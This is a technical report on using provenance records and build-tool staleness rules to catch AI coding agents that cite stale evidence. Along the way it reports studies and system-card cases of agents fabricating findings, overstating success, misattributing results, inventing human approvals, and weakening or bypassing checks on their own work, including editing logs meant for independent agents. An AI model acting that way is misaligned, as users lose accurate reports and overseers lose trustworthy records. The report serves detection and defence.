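# Provenance Tracking for Fresh and Stale Evidence in AI Agents' Work

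## What stale evidence is and how often agents report it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools. A coding agent, for example, edits files, runs programs and tests, and finishes with a written report of what it did and found. People who delegate work to agents rarely watch every step. They use the report to decide whether to merge a code change or deploy a new version. Other agents that continue the work later often start from the same report.

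Some of these reports cite stale evidence, which is a real result from the wrong version of the thing they describe. For example, a test passes, the code then changes, and the agent reports the pass for the changed code. Programmers and scientists had this problem long before AI agents did, and they built tools that record what each result came from and compare that record with the current code or data. Whether such records can keep stale evidence out of agents' reports depends partly on how the tools work and partly on how much of agents' false reporting comes from stale evidence.

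### An example

Suppose an agent is improving a program that trains a classifier and measures its accuracy.

1. The agent runs the program on version A of the code. This run, R1, finishes and writes a file, results.json, with an accuracy of 0.874.
2. The agent edits preprocess.py, the script that cleans the data before training. The code is now version B.
3. The agent starts run R2 on version B. R2 crashes before it reaches the line that writes the results.
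4. Nothing has deleted or overwritten results.json, so the file from R1 is still in place.
5. The agent opens results.json, finds 0.874 and reports it as the accuracy of version B.

A program computed the number from real data, and the agent copied it correctly, but it is version A's score. No run has measured version B, which might score higher, lower, or also 0.874. An agent that starts R2 in the background and then looks only at the results file would naturally make this mistake, without any intent to deceive.

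An artifact is any stored item, which here includes preprocess.py, the dataset, results.json and the error log from R2. A claim is a checkable statement about a particular state of the code, the data or the world, such as "version B reaches 0.874". Misattribution is reporting a real result as if it came from a different run, object or version, as the agent did in its report.

Provenance is the record of what an artifact came from, which process made it, when, and who was responsible for it. For results.json, a full record would include run R1, version A of the code, the dataset, the time, and the agent that started the run. The file holds only a number, so unless a tool recorded the rest while R1 was running, a person who opens the file after the crash cannot reliably tell which version of the code produced it.

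Much of this record-keeping relies on content hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's bytes. In practice, any change to the bytes changes the hash. If a tool hashes preprocess.py when R1 begins and again after the edit, the two hashes differ, which shows that results.json came from code that no longer matches the working copy. The hash of results.json is the same before and after R2. This suggests that R2 didn't write the file but doesn't prove it, because a successful R2 could have written exactly the same bytes. Determining which run wrote the file requires a record of the runs as well as the hashes.

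A cache stores earlier results, which a tool reuses when their recorded inputs match the current ones. If a cache had stored the 0.874 with the hash of every file that R1 read, a tool asked for version B's accuracy would have found no match and started a new run. The leftover results.json is in effect a cache without this comparison, so the old result stays available under the same name even after the code changes.

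### Two meanings of "fresh"

Someone who asks for fresh test results may want to know whether the results hold for the current code, whether somebody has just run the tests, or both. Either can be true without the other.

Evidence is fresh if it still holds for the state the claim describes, however long ago the run took place. It is stale if it comes from a state that differs from the described one in a way that matters to the claim. Whether the agent carried out a run for this claim is a separate question. This report calls such a run a new execution, to distinguish it from a valid result that the agent reused from an earlier run. Both new executions and reused results can provide fresh or stale evidence.

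| | New execution | Reused result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | R2 finishes on version B, and the agent cites its result for version B. | After R1 the agent corrects only a spelling mistake in the README file, then cites 0.874 for the current code. |
| Stale | R2 finishes, but it loads a cleaned dataset that version A's preprocess.py had saved to disk. | R2 crashes, and the agent cites R1's 0.874 for version B. |

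Reusing a result that is still fresh is ordinary good practice. Test tools with a cache do this when they report a pass without rerunning a test whose recorded inputs have not changed. A result from last year can still be valid if nothing it depends on has changed.

The newly run but stale result is easier to overlook. In that case, a real run on version B wrote results.json a minute ago, but the number still reflects the old way of cleaning the data. A recent timestamp can be misleading for simpler reasons too. If an agent runs a test, edits the code and writes its report within three minutes, the test result is stale despite being only minutes old. Copying an old file can also give it a new modification time without changing where its contents came from.

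Staleness also depends on the claim, so the same file can be fresh evidence for one claim and stale evidence for another. The 0.874 will always be good evidence that R1 reached that accuracy on version A. A saved web page remains good evidence of the price it showed on the day the agent saved it, but becomes stale evidence of the current price once the seller changes it. No reused result, however valid, can support the claim "I ran the tests again after the edit", because that claim is that a new run took place.

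The phrase "in a way that matters" is vague. Correcting a README doesn't affect a measured accuracy, but rewriting a preprocessing script might. It is harder to tell whether an updated library or a different machine matters, so an automatic check needs a rule for such cases.

### Fabrication and overstated success

Agents also make false reports for reasons that have nothing to do with versions, and a provenance record is of less help with some of them. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published several examples in June 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos 5. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.)

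In one example, Claude fabricated a finding while helping a user write up bugs in a new feature for storing credentials. Claude opened a test session to investigate a possible naming collision, did nothing further in it, and then described the collision as an actual problem in the test report. When the user pushed back, Claude looked at the session again and found that it contained no events. Requiring a recorded run for every finding would catch this immediately, provided the agent cannot add the missing entry to the record itself.

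Another example is closer to overstated success. After editing a workflow for revenue reports, Claude ran static checks, a type-check and some simulations, and told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". It had never executed the workflow, which failed as soon as the user ran it. The checks' recorded inputs could match the current version exactly and the claim would still be false, because the checks covered much less than "end-to-end" implies. A provenance record would list which commands ran, but a person or another program would still have to judge whether those commands support the claim.

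Evidence is stale when it comes from a real run, but what the run used doesn't match what the claim describes. The result may still fully support a claim about the version the run used. If a tool has recorded what the run used, a program can often detect the mismatch without understanding the task. Provenance is therefore best suited to catching this kind of false report, although it is less effective when the record leaves out an input.

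### How often it happens

Stale evidence accounts for a minority of false reporting by agents, and only a small minority in the most detailed count. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They call a report unfaithful if it makes a false or unsupported claim about the agent's actions and results.

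To identify the kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers collected 395 claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Two of the researchers independently sorted 339 of these claims into eleven subtypes, with fairly good agreement (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

| Category | Claims (share of 339) | Subtypes and number of claims |
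|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Quantities 11; which actions took place 13; outcomes of checks 21 |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong source 3; wrong object 13; wrong artifact state 12 |
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Completeness 110; handling of conditions 71; an intermediate result taken as proof that something works 56 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported causes 25; incorrect rules 17 |

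A claim can have more than one label, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The most relevant subtype here is "wrong artifact state", in which the agent attributes real work or results from one state to another. It accounts for 12 claims, or 3.5%. Provenance records could plausibly help with some related subtypes too. In one wrong-object case, the agent edited a list on a settings page but reported that it had changed the card the user asked about. A record of which file changed would have exposed the error. But nearly seven in ten of the claims overstated success, and the evidence for those may well have come from the right version.

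Yang and colleagues also measured how common unfaithful reports are in general. They randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that were reports of work. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

The two percentages can't be multiplied to estimate how many reports contain stale evidence, because the 37.24% is a share of reports in a random sample, while the 3.5% is a share of claims, all from cases that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Stale claims could be more common in ordinary reports than among the admitted cases, since a stale number looks exactly like a correct one and is hard to notice. The researchers broke down only the admitted cases by subtype.

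A further reason for caution is that another 56 claims were collected but could not be classified. The surviving records did not establish the state of the work at the time, which is the information needed to recognise a wrong artifact state. On the extreme assumption that all 56 were errors of this kind, the count would rise from 12 of 339 to 68 of 395, or about 17%, which is still a minority.

In case r4587, the agent pushed a fix and reported that production, the live service, was "deployed and healthy". But the healthy result was for an older commit (a saved version of the code). Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. As in the results.json example, the agent reported a true result for the old version as if it applied to the new one. A user who relied on the report would have believed that the fix was already working.

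Case r4055 is the reverse, because the agent credited new work to an earlier state. It pushed a fix for a release workflow and said that the fix was "already on that PR", meaning a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review and merge. The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the fix was on the branch but not in the merged code. Nothing in this case is old in the usual sense, so the 12 claims are the nearest available count of stale evidence but don't match the definition perfectly. The two cases are much alike for a checking tool, which would in both compare the commit behind the evidence with the commit that the claim describes.

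Across all types of admitted false claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time, though the median time was under six minutes. Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which detects unfaithful claims by comparing a report with the agent's earlier actions. It reached a macro-F1 score of 93.06%, against 80.42% for a simple request to the same model. Macro-F1 averages over faithful and unfaithful claims and penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

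Some kinds of work seem to produce a larger share of stale evidence. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. In the Creation tasks, an agent starts with an empty workspace and a written requirement, and can test its work on two sample cases before the benchmark freezes the code. The researchers compared 42 final reports from these tasks with records of what the agents had done. In six reports, the agent claimed to have completed something, but the records contradicted the claim. In four of the six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

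One of them is a clear case of stale evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final entry point of its program produced the required output for both sample cases, but the frozen file differed from every version it had run because, as in the invented example, an edit came after the last run. For the other three, the published description does not make clear whether an earlier version had run (stale evidence) or nothing relevant had run (closer to fabrication).

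Four out of six is a majority, but of a very small number. The task design probably also contributes, because an agent that keeps editing until the workspace freezes can easily finish on an edit it never tests. Wang and colleagues also describe a report from a different group of tasks in which GPT-5.5 listed improvements it had made to a file in a later round. The benchmark had selected the code from an earlier round, in which that file was byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent had received. Comparing content hashes would have revealed this immediately. In all nine unsupported reports across the two groups of tasks, the agent claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. When the budget for checking is limited, it makes sense to start with the reports that claim completion.

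Broader surveys estimate how common false reporting is but don't separate out reports based on stale evidence. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions, partly from SWE-chat and partly from Transluce's own work. A language model judged whether the agent had "oversold" its work, meaning it left the user with a better impression than the evidence in the session supported. It found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. Severe cases made up 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions respectively. In some of these, the agent said a review had passed before it was complete, and in others it invented a human approval.

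The SWE-chat figure is close to the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found, but this is weak confirmation because both studies used the same collection, and one counted sessions while the other counted reports. The same test gave a rate of 34.7% in one group of users and 5.7% in the other, so there is probably no single rate of false reporting that holds for all coding agents. The two groups may differ in their models, tasks and work habits, and the study does not separate the effects of these differences.

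Transluce also found agents weakening or bypassing checks on their own work in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.7% of its own sessions. Some of those agents wrote entries in execution logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit. This matters for provenance because readers can't trust a record more than they trust whatever wrote it.

For the June 2026 system card, Anthropic used Claude to find and group clear mistakes in 886 cases of its own staff's daily use of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 3 it invented details it had never observed. These rates, all under 5%, are much lower than those from SWE-chat. The search covered only problems that were unambiguous and seemed fixable, or that a competent employee would not have caused, so it would have missed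 many of the smaller overstatements that the other studies counted.

None of these groups is specific to stale evidence, and the wording of a report can easily hide whether its evidence was stale. In one example, Claude reported that a production release it was monitoring looked healthy, but it had searched for only one type of error while tens of thousands of another type piled up. The claim sounds almost the same as the one in r4587. Comparing versions would have caught the mistake in r4587 but not this one, because Claude was watching the right release.

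Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Mythos 5.1 gives no comparable counts. It reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim to have completed a task, but also that it "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts" and exaggerates how complete its work is. So the problem has probably become smaller but not gone away. All of these figures concern coding agents and their users, though researchers have also studied misattributed numbers in agent-written scientific papers.

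The June card contains one real case that matches the invented example almost exactly. It comes from a session that Anthropic chose because its value was close to the median for its type of work. An engineer asked Claude to run a script that translated a set of safety-test prompts into six languages. The run succeeded, and Claude then prepared a pull request and described it as "verified by tonight's run". But the code had changed since the run, and the engineer had to push Claude to run the final version from end to end.

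## Recording where a result came from with W3C PROV

To trace results.json back to version A, a program needs a record that links the file to the run that wrote it, and the run to the files it read. The best-established general vocabulary for such records is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, published in April 2013. It predates today's AI agents and can describe anything with a history, including paintings, news pages and used cars.

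### The data model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of thing. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file with particular contents. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. R1, R2 and the edit to preprocess.py are activities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. Agents in this sense include people, organisations and running software, so a coding agent, its user and the user's employer could all be PROV agents in one record.

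Because an entity has fixed aspects, one thing that changes over time corresponds to several entities. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which may be one entity before the trip and another after it. Similarly, versions A and B of preprocess.py are two entities that share a file name. If a record identified the script by name alone, nobody could tell the versions apart or use the record to find stale results.

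PROV then connects these things with relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | R1 read version A of preprocess.py |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing a new entity | R1 wrote results.json |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity is a transformation or update of another, or builds on it | The score depends on the dataset |
| wasRevisionOf | A derivation whose result is a revised version of the original | Version B revises version A |
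| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another produced, without naming it | The agent chose its edit after seeing R1's output |
| wasAssociatedWith | A PROV agent had a role in an activity | The coding agent started R1 |
| wasInvalidatedBy | An activity destroyed an entity or brought it to an end | A cleanup step deletes error.log |

The records "R1 used this file" and "R1 wrote results.json" do not together imply that the result was derived from the file. For example, a painter may mix a colour and never apply it to the canvas, and W3C would not normally count the finished painting as derived from that paint. PROV leaves open how to establish a derivation. A freshness check can rely on the derivations that someone recorded, or it can treat every file a run used as a possible influence. The second option is safer, but it marks a result as stale even when the only file that changed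 is one the run opened and never needed.

### The example as a PROV record

PROV has a notation for human readers, PROV-N. In it, a short record of the example could look like this, with invented times and with hashes cut to four characters:

```
entity(ex:preA, [ex:path="preprocess.py", ex:sha256="3f9a"])
entity(ex:preB, [ex:path="preprocess.py", ex:sha256="b27c"])
entity(ex:data, [ex:path="train.csv",     ex:sha256="91de"])
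entity(ex:res1, [ex:path="results.json",  ex:sha256="c405"])
entity(ex:log2, [ex:path="error.log",     ex:sha256="7e18"])
agent(ex:coder, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

activity(ex:R1, 2026-12-01T10:00:00, 2026-12-01T10:12:00, [ex:exit="0"])
wasAssociatedWith(ex:R1, ex:coder)
used(ex:R1, ex:preA, 2026-12-01T10:00:02)
used(ex:R1, ex:data, 2026-12-01T10:00:03)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:res1, ex:R1, 2026-12-01T10:11:58)

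activity(ex:edit, 2026-12-01T10:20:00, 2026-12-01T10:21:00)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:preB, ex:edit, 2026-12-01T10:21:00)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:preB, ex:preA, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])

activity(ex:R2, 2026-12-01T10:25:00, 2026-12-01T10:26:00, [ex:exit="1"])
wasAssociatedWith(ex:R2, ex:coder)
used(ex:R2, ex:preB, 2026-12-01T10:25:02)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:log2, ex:R2, 2026-12-01T10:26:00)
```

The notation expresses a revision as a derivation with a special type. The prefix "ex:" marks names made up for this example. PROV has no built-in field for a content hash or an exit code (the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded), so each tool has to add them as extra attributes. A full record would also list the training script and every other file that R1 read.

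To find out where the 0.874 came from, a program first hashes the results.json that is on disk now and gets c405. It then looks up that hash. PROV records also have a form that works with SPARQL, a standard query language for linked data, in which the question is:

```
SELECT ?run ?path ?hash WHERE {
  ?result ex:sha256 "c405" ;
          prov:wasGeneratedBy ?run .
  ?run    prov:used ?input .
  ?input  ex:path ?path ;
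          ex:sha256 ?hash .
}
```

The query returns two rows, both with R1 as the run. One lists preprocess.py with the hash 3f9a, and the other lists train.csv with the hash 91de. The program now hashes the current preprocess.py and gets b27c, so the score does not come from the current code. A query for everything that R2 generated returns only error.log.

The query starts from the hash because different versions of the file can all be named results.json. If R2 had finished and written the same bytes, the query would return both runs, and the agent could properly cite 0.874 for version B.

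### What the ordering rules can catch

A record can contradict itself, for example by listing a run that read a file before the file existed. De Nies (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, sets out rules that a record must satisfy to count as valid. Most of the rules that matter here concern the order of events:

- An activity starts before it ends, and uses and generates entities in between.
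- An entity's generation comes before any use of it, and every use comes before its invalidation.
- If one entity derives from another, the original came into existence strictly earlier.

In the first two rules, "before" includes "at the same moment". To test a record, a program adds the statements that the existing ones imply and merges statements about the same thing. It then builds a graph with an arrow from each event to any event that must follow it. If the arrows form a loop that includes a "strictly earlier" step, the record is invalid because no possible history fits it.

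Suppose the agent wrote version B in response to the 0.874, and the record lists version B as derived from results.json. If someone adds that results.json derives from version B, each file would have to be older than the other, so the test fails.

The mistake in the running example passes the test. Suppose a tool rewrites one line of the record to name R2 as the run that generated results.json, but leaves the generation time at 10:11:58, thirteen minutes before R2 started. The record is still valid because the rules ignore clock times. Computers' clocks can disagree, so PROV orders events only by what their relations imply. Luc Moreau, one of PROV's editors, explained on the working group's mailing list that an application could check more if it knows all the times come from one clock. A coding agent on a single machine usually has only one clock, so comparing the times would expose the wrong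 line. The comparison would not catch the mistake if the tool had also written a plausible time.

A "valid" PROV record is therefore a consistent one. A companion note from W3C (2013) treats PROV statements as logical formulas, and a record is valid if some possible history would make them all true, even if that history isn't what happened.

### What PROV leaves out

PROV has no rule for deciding when a result is out of date. The record above holds the two hashes, but a separate program has to compare them, and somebody has to specify which differences make the result stale.

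PROV's wasInvalidatedBy relation records that something has been destroyed or used up, or has expired, which is different from evidence going stale. In W3C's examples, a plane crash destroys a Picasso, Bob finishes his soup, and a two-for-one beer offer lapses at the end of happy hour. The beer offer is the closest to stale evidence, since a printed voucher may still exist after the offer expires. A tool could likewise mark results.json as invalidated by the edit. But if the agent later used the file in a table comparing the two versions, it would break PROV's rule that every use must come before invalidation. PROV invalidates the file as a whole, even though a file that is stale evidence for one claim can still support another.

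*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, adapts PROV's idea of invalidation. Invalidating a record in this scheme marks it as unusable from a certain time but keeps it in place, so people can still see what the agent relied on. The survey also adds relations for "supports" and "contradicts", which have no counterpart in PROV. PROV describes how things came about but doesn't compare their contents, so it can express that the agent's report used results.json, but not whether the file supports the sentence "version B reaches 0.874".

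PROV records can also leave out a lot, since most fields are optional, including all times. A tool may record that results.json appeared at 10:11:58 without naming the activity that produced it. That statement is valid, but it doesn't help a reader find the version of the code. A missing input is harder to notice. If R2 had succeeded using a cleaned dataset left over from version A, and no tool had recorded that input, the record would link the new score to version B's code and nothing in it would look wrong.

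### PROV-AGENT

PROV's terms fit an AI agent's work quite naturally. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats each tool call as an activity and its output as an entity, and traces responsibility from a sub-agent to the agent that directs it, then to the people in charge. But dozens of calls, several sub-agents and searches over thousands of documents produce a graph too large to query quickly while the agent is working.

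Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended PROV for scientific workflows, which are chains of computing steps, in which AI agents make some of the decisions. Their model adds these classes:

| Class | PROV type | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | Agent | The AI agent responsible for a step |
| AgentTool | Activity | One execution of a tool by the agent |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to a language model or similar model |
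| Prompt, ResponseData | Entity | What the call sent and what came back |
| AIModel | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings, such as temperature |
| Task | Activity | An ordinary step with no AI agent |
| DomainData | Entity | The inputs and outputs of the work itself |

When a tool relies on a model's answer, a wasInformedBy relation connects the tool's execution to the model call that produced the answer. Other classes record telemetry, such as processor use, and the machine that ran each step. These records form one graph, so a person can trace a final output back through the agent's decision to the prompt, and then to the data behind the prompt.

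The records come from Flowcept, an open-source system developed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A programmer puts a decorator, a short line of code, above a Python function to run extra code whenever the program calls that function. Flowcept's decorator for agent tools records the function's inputs and outputs and links them to the agent. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response. Flowcept streams the records to a central service, which converts them to a common format and stores them in a database.

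Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on metal 3D printing. Sensors take measurements as the printer builds a part layer by layer. A physics model predicts how different control choices would affect the coming layers, and another step scores the choices. An agent using GPT-4o then picks one, and its decision becomes part of the input for the next layer, so a single bad decision can affect many later ones. The researchers described five questions that people could use the graph to answer, such as what data lay behind a decision, which prompt and response led to a surprising decision, and where an error began and how far it spread.

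They called this evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still being developed, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the real one. They showed that the graph can express such questions, but did not measure how often people find the right cause with it or how much of the work goes unrecorded.

PROV-AGENT would be good at catching some stale evidence. If the agent chose the settings for layer 8 using the scores from layer 7, the graph would show the mistake, because each layer's scores are a separate entity and the decision would be linked to layer 7's. PROV-AGENT is much weaker when the code changes. The implementation recorded only the agent's ID and name, although the data model has room for more, including which version-controlled code the model and its tools were using.

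Suppose R1 had been a decorated function that took the dataset's name and returned 0.874. Flowcept would record the call, the dataset's name, the score and the time. But preprocess.py is not an argument of the function, so a call after the edit would produce a record with the same inputs. A person could notice that the edit came later if another tool had recorded it. The function could easily also record the current commit and a hash of any uncommitted changes, but somebody has to set this up before the run.

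*K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents an open-source AI research assistant, records provenance by observing the agent's files from outside. It contrasts this method with capture from inside the agent's own program, as in PROV-AGENT. Observing from outside does not require a programmer to add a decorator to every function.

### Asking a language model about the record

Few people want to write SPARQL, and a coding agent would also need a way to consult the record. A follow-up paper, *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), uses language models to answer ordinary English questions about Flowcept's records. The model receives a summary of which fields exist, with a few sample values, rather than the whole database. It then writes short code to search the recent records, and a program runs the code and shows the answer.

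The researchers tested five models on 20 questions about a small artificial workflow and used GPT and Claude to judge the answers. GPT-4 scored 0.06 out of 1 with only basic instructions. It scored 0.97 when it also had examples, the summary of fields and guidelines for writing queries. The guidelines made the most difference. They covered details a model cannot easily guess, such as which field to use for a time range. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, though each slightly favoured its own model.

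On a real chemistry workflow running on the Frontier supercomputer, the system answered eight of ten published questions correctly or partly correctly. One wrong answer was a small case of misattribution. When asked how many atoms the parent molecule had, the system answered 81, the total for all the molecules in the records, instead of 9, the number in the parent molecule, ethanol.

The models in this test are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the questions were easier than some that a freshness check involves. Flowcept stores a task's inputs and outputs in one record, so tracing a score to the files its run used takes a single lookup. If one of those files came from an earlier run, the search has to continue through that run's record, and perhaps through several more. Souza and colleagues left such multi-step searches for future work. There is little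 reason to have a model write the query for a freshness check, because the query is the same every time and a fixed program can run it.

### Packages and plain lists of hashes

A PROV record describes files but doesn't contain them. If nobody kept version A of preprocess.py, the record shows that the script has changed but not whether the change was a new comment or a new way of cleaning the data.

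*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) introduced Workflow Run RO-Crate, which keeps the files and their history together. An RO-Crate is a folder of research files with one metadata file that describes them. For each run, the metadata has a CreateAction entry that links to the program, the inputs, the outputs and the person or organisation responsible. It can also hold the start and end times, whether the run succeeded, and any error.

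The format comes in three levels of detail. The simplest, Process Run Crate, describes programs that someone ran one after another. Leo and colleagues give the example of a user who extracts the first ten lines of a file with one command and sorts them with another. The record links the two commands because the output of the first is the input of the second. An AI agent working at a command line produces a similar history. The other two levels describe runs of a predefined workflow, one as a whole and the other step by step.

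Leo and colleagues designed the format partly because earlier extensions of PROV had not spread. Each extension tended to work with a single workflow system, and the extensions were not directly compatible with each other. Six workflow systems had adopted the new format by the time of the paper, and the researchers also mapped its terms to PROV. They required few fields to make adoption easy, so a valid crate, like a valid PROV record, can lack details that a freshness check needs. A crate may still be enough for inspecting old work. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which describes a research workbench with its own package format, points out that rerunning the work also requires the original inputs and the conditions in which the program ran.

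The simplest alternative is to have the script that starts each run also write a manifest, which is a text file describing the run. For R1, the manifest might contain the command, the exit code, and the path and hash of every input and output.

| | PROV record | Workflow Run RO-Crate | Manifest of hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can show that preprocess.py changed after R1 | Yes, if the tool adds hashes | Yes, by comparing files or hashes | Yes |
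| Can show what changed | Only if someone kept the old file | Yes, if the crate includes the old file | Only if someone kept the old file |
| Follows a result back through several runs | Yes | Yes | Only by matching hashes across manifests |
| Records who was responsible | Yes | Yes | Only if the script adds it |
| Other tools can read it | Many, though extensions differ | Those that support the format | Usually only the tool that wrote it |
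| Has a rule for staleness | No | No | No |

For one agent working on one project, a manifest would catch the error in the running example just as well as PROV and would take far less setup. PROV and RO-Crate are more useful when results pass between agents or organisations, or when a result depends on a long chain of earlier runs.

### The minimum record

Whatever the format, a check for stale evidence needs only a few facts about each run. None of the formats requires all of them.

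| Field | Value for R1 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each output | results.json, c405 | Finding the right record for the file that the agent cites |
| Run ID and outcome | R1, exit code 0 | Telling R1's output from R2's, and a finished run from a crashed one |
| Path and hash of each input | preprocess.py, 3f9a; train.csv, 91de | Comparing what the run used with what the claim describes |
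| Command and settings | The training command and its random seed | Noticing a changed option when no file has changed |
| Environment | Library versions or a hash of the container image | Noticing an updated library |
| Origin of the entry | The program that launched R1 | Judging how far to trust the other fields |

The last field is there because records differ in reliability. Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes between links that the software running the agent logged automatically, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared itself. They consider the agent's own declarations the weakest. An agent that believed R2 wrote results.json would record that, whether or not it was true.

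A language model that helped produce the result, for instance by grading the classifier's answers, is also an input. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of the field, recommends recording the model's name and version, the exact input it received, its settings, and the rule that turned its output into a decision. The name alone is not enough to tell whether the grader has changed, because a provider may update a model without renaming it.

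Start and end times help in checking freshness, but they are necessary only when the agent claims that a new execution took place after the edit.

The check also requires the version that the agent's claim is about, which no record of R1 can supply. A program can compare "Version B reaches 0.874" with the record once it has the hashes of version B's files. If the agent writes only "accuracy is now 0.874", the program has to assume that "now" means the files as they were when the agent wrote the sentence, and somebody must have recorded those hashes too.

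## How build and workflow tools decide that a result is out of date

A record such as R1's contains the facts needed for a staleness check, but a program also needs a rule for deciding from those facts whether a result is stale. Build tools, which run the steps that turn source files into a finished program, have had such rules since the 1970s. Workflow systems run chains of scientific programs in much the same way. Both save time by skipping any step whose earlier result still holds, so both have to determine which results are out of date.

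Build and workflow tools can misjudge whether a result is out of date in two ways. In a false alarm, the tool marks a result as stale when nothing the result depends on has changed, which causes an unnecessary rerun. In a missed change, the tool leaves a result marked as fresh although something the result depends on has changed, and an agent that trusts the mark will report a stale result.

### Comparing modification times

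Make, the oldest of these tools still in wide use, reads a text file called a makefile. It lists each output, the files that the output depends on, and the command that produces it. For the running example it might contain:

```
results.json: preprocess.py train.py train.csv
	python train.py
```

Make runs the command if results.json does not exist or if any of the listed files has a later modification time. R1 wrote results.json at 10:11:58 and the agent saved version B of preprocess.py at 10:21:00, so Make treats the result as out of date from then on, including after R2 crashes. The command `make -q results.json` checks this without running anything and returns a non-zero exit code if the file is out of date. Running this check before opening results.json would have exposed the error.

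Modification times can mislead Make in several ways:

- **Edits during a run.** Suppose the agent had edited preprocess.py at 10:05, after R1 had read it. R1 still writes results.json at 10:11:58, so the output is newer than the edit and Make misses the change. Agents that start long runs in the background and keep working could easily do this.
- **Restored files.** Make works only if timestamps move forward, and backup software can break this assumption, as Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones point out in *Build Systems à la Carte* (2020). If a backup tool puts back a different preprocess.py with its original, older date, Make skips the rerun.
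- **Clock errors.** A file server whose clock is 15 minutes slow would date the 10:21 edit to 10:06, before R1 finished.
- **Copied outputs.** Copying results.json, or updating its date with the `touch` command, can make it look newer than the edit.
- **Checkouts.** Git, the most common version-control tool, gives the current time to each file it rewrites. If the agent switches to another branch and back, preprocess.py may have the same contents and a new date, which causes a false alarm.

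Make also does not normally detect a change to the command. If the agent edits the makefile so that training makes 20 passes over the data instead of 10, Make leaves the old results.json in place. Mokhov and colleagues call a tool "self-tracking" if it also reruns a step when the step's own instructions change. Few software build tools do this, but Excel does, recalculating a cell when someone edits its formula.

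### Comparing hashes

A stronger rule compares contents instead of dates. When a step finishes, the tool hashes everything that went into it and stores this hash, known as the key, with the result:

```
key = H(inputs, command, environment, tool versions)

A stored result is reusable if:
    the key computed now = the key stored with the result
```

H is the hash function. The inputs are the paths and content hashes of the files that the step reads. The environment includes environment variables, which are named settings that a program can read from the system. Tool versions cover the compiler or interpreter and its libraries. A change in any item changes the key.

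In the running example, the edit to preprocess.py changes the key, so the tool will not reuse the 0.874 score. If the agent undoes the edit, the old key matches again and the old score is valid for the current code. Make would wrongly mark the score as out of date because the restored script has a new modification time.

The tool will miss a change to anything that affects the result but isn't in the key, and it can mark a result as out of date when nothing that affects it has changed if the key includes irrelevant things. Even a perfect key shows only that the ingredients are the same, and a program that uses random numbers may produce a different result from the same ingredients.

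The tool must also hash the version of each file that the run read. If the agent edits preprocess.py during R1 and the tool hashes it afterwards, version A's score gets version B's key. Bazel, an open-source build tool from Google, has a similar known problem. It may upload an invalid result to a team's shared cache if someone changes an input file during a build. Bazel's developers provide an optional check for such changes and advise against modifying source files during a build. An agent that needs to keep editing can start each run from a separate copy of the code.

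Sometimes a tool can't tell in advance what a step will read. Excel's INDIRECT function, for example, takes the name of a cell as text, so the formula may read a different cell each time. Excel therefore recalculates every formula that uses INDIRECT. Mokhov and colleagues explain that it is safe for Excel to mark too many cells as out of date, but not too few. The same preference makes sense for an agent's evidence, because an unnecessary rerun usually does less harm than a false report.

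### Traces and early cutoff

A single key is enough for one step, but most results come from several. Suppose the agent's program first cleans the data and then trains and scores the classifier:

```
preprocess.py ──┐
                ├──> clean.csv ──┐
train.csv ──────┘                ├──> results.json
train.py ────────────────────────┘
```

Mokhov and colleagues call the record of one step a trace. A verifying trace lists the hash of the output and the hash of each file that the step depended on. After R1, the two traces are:

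| Output | Dependencies |
|---|---|
| clean.csv, 6ab0 | preprocess.py, 3f9a; train.csv, 91de |
| results.json, c405 | train.py, 55e1; clean.csv, 6ab0 |

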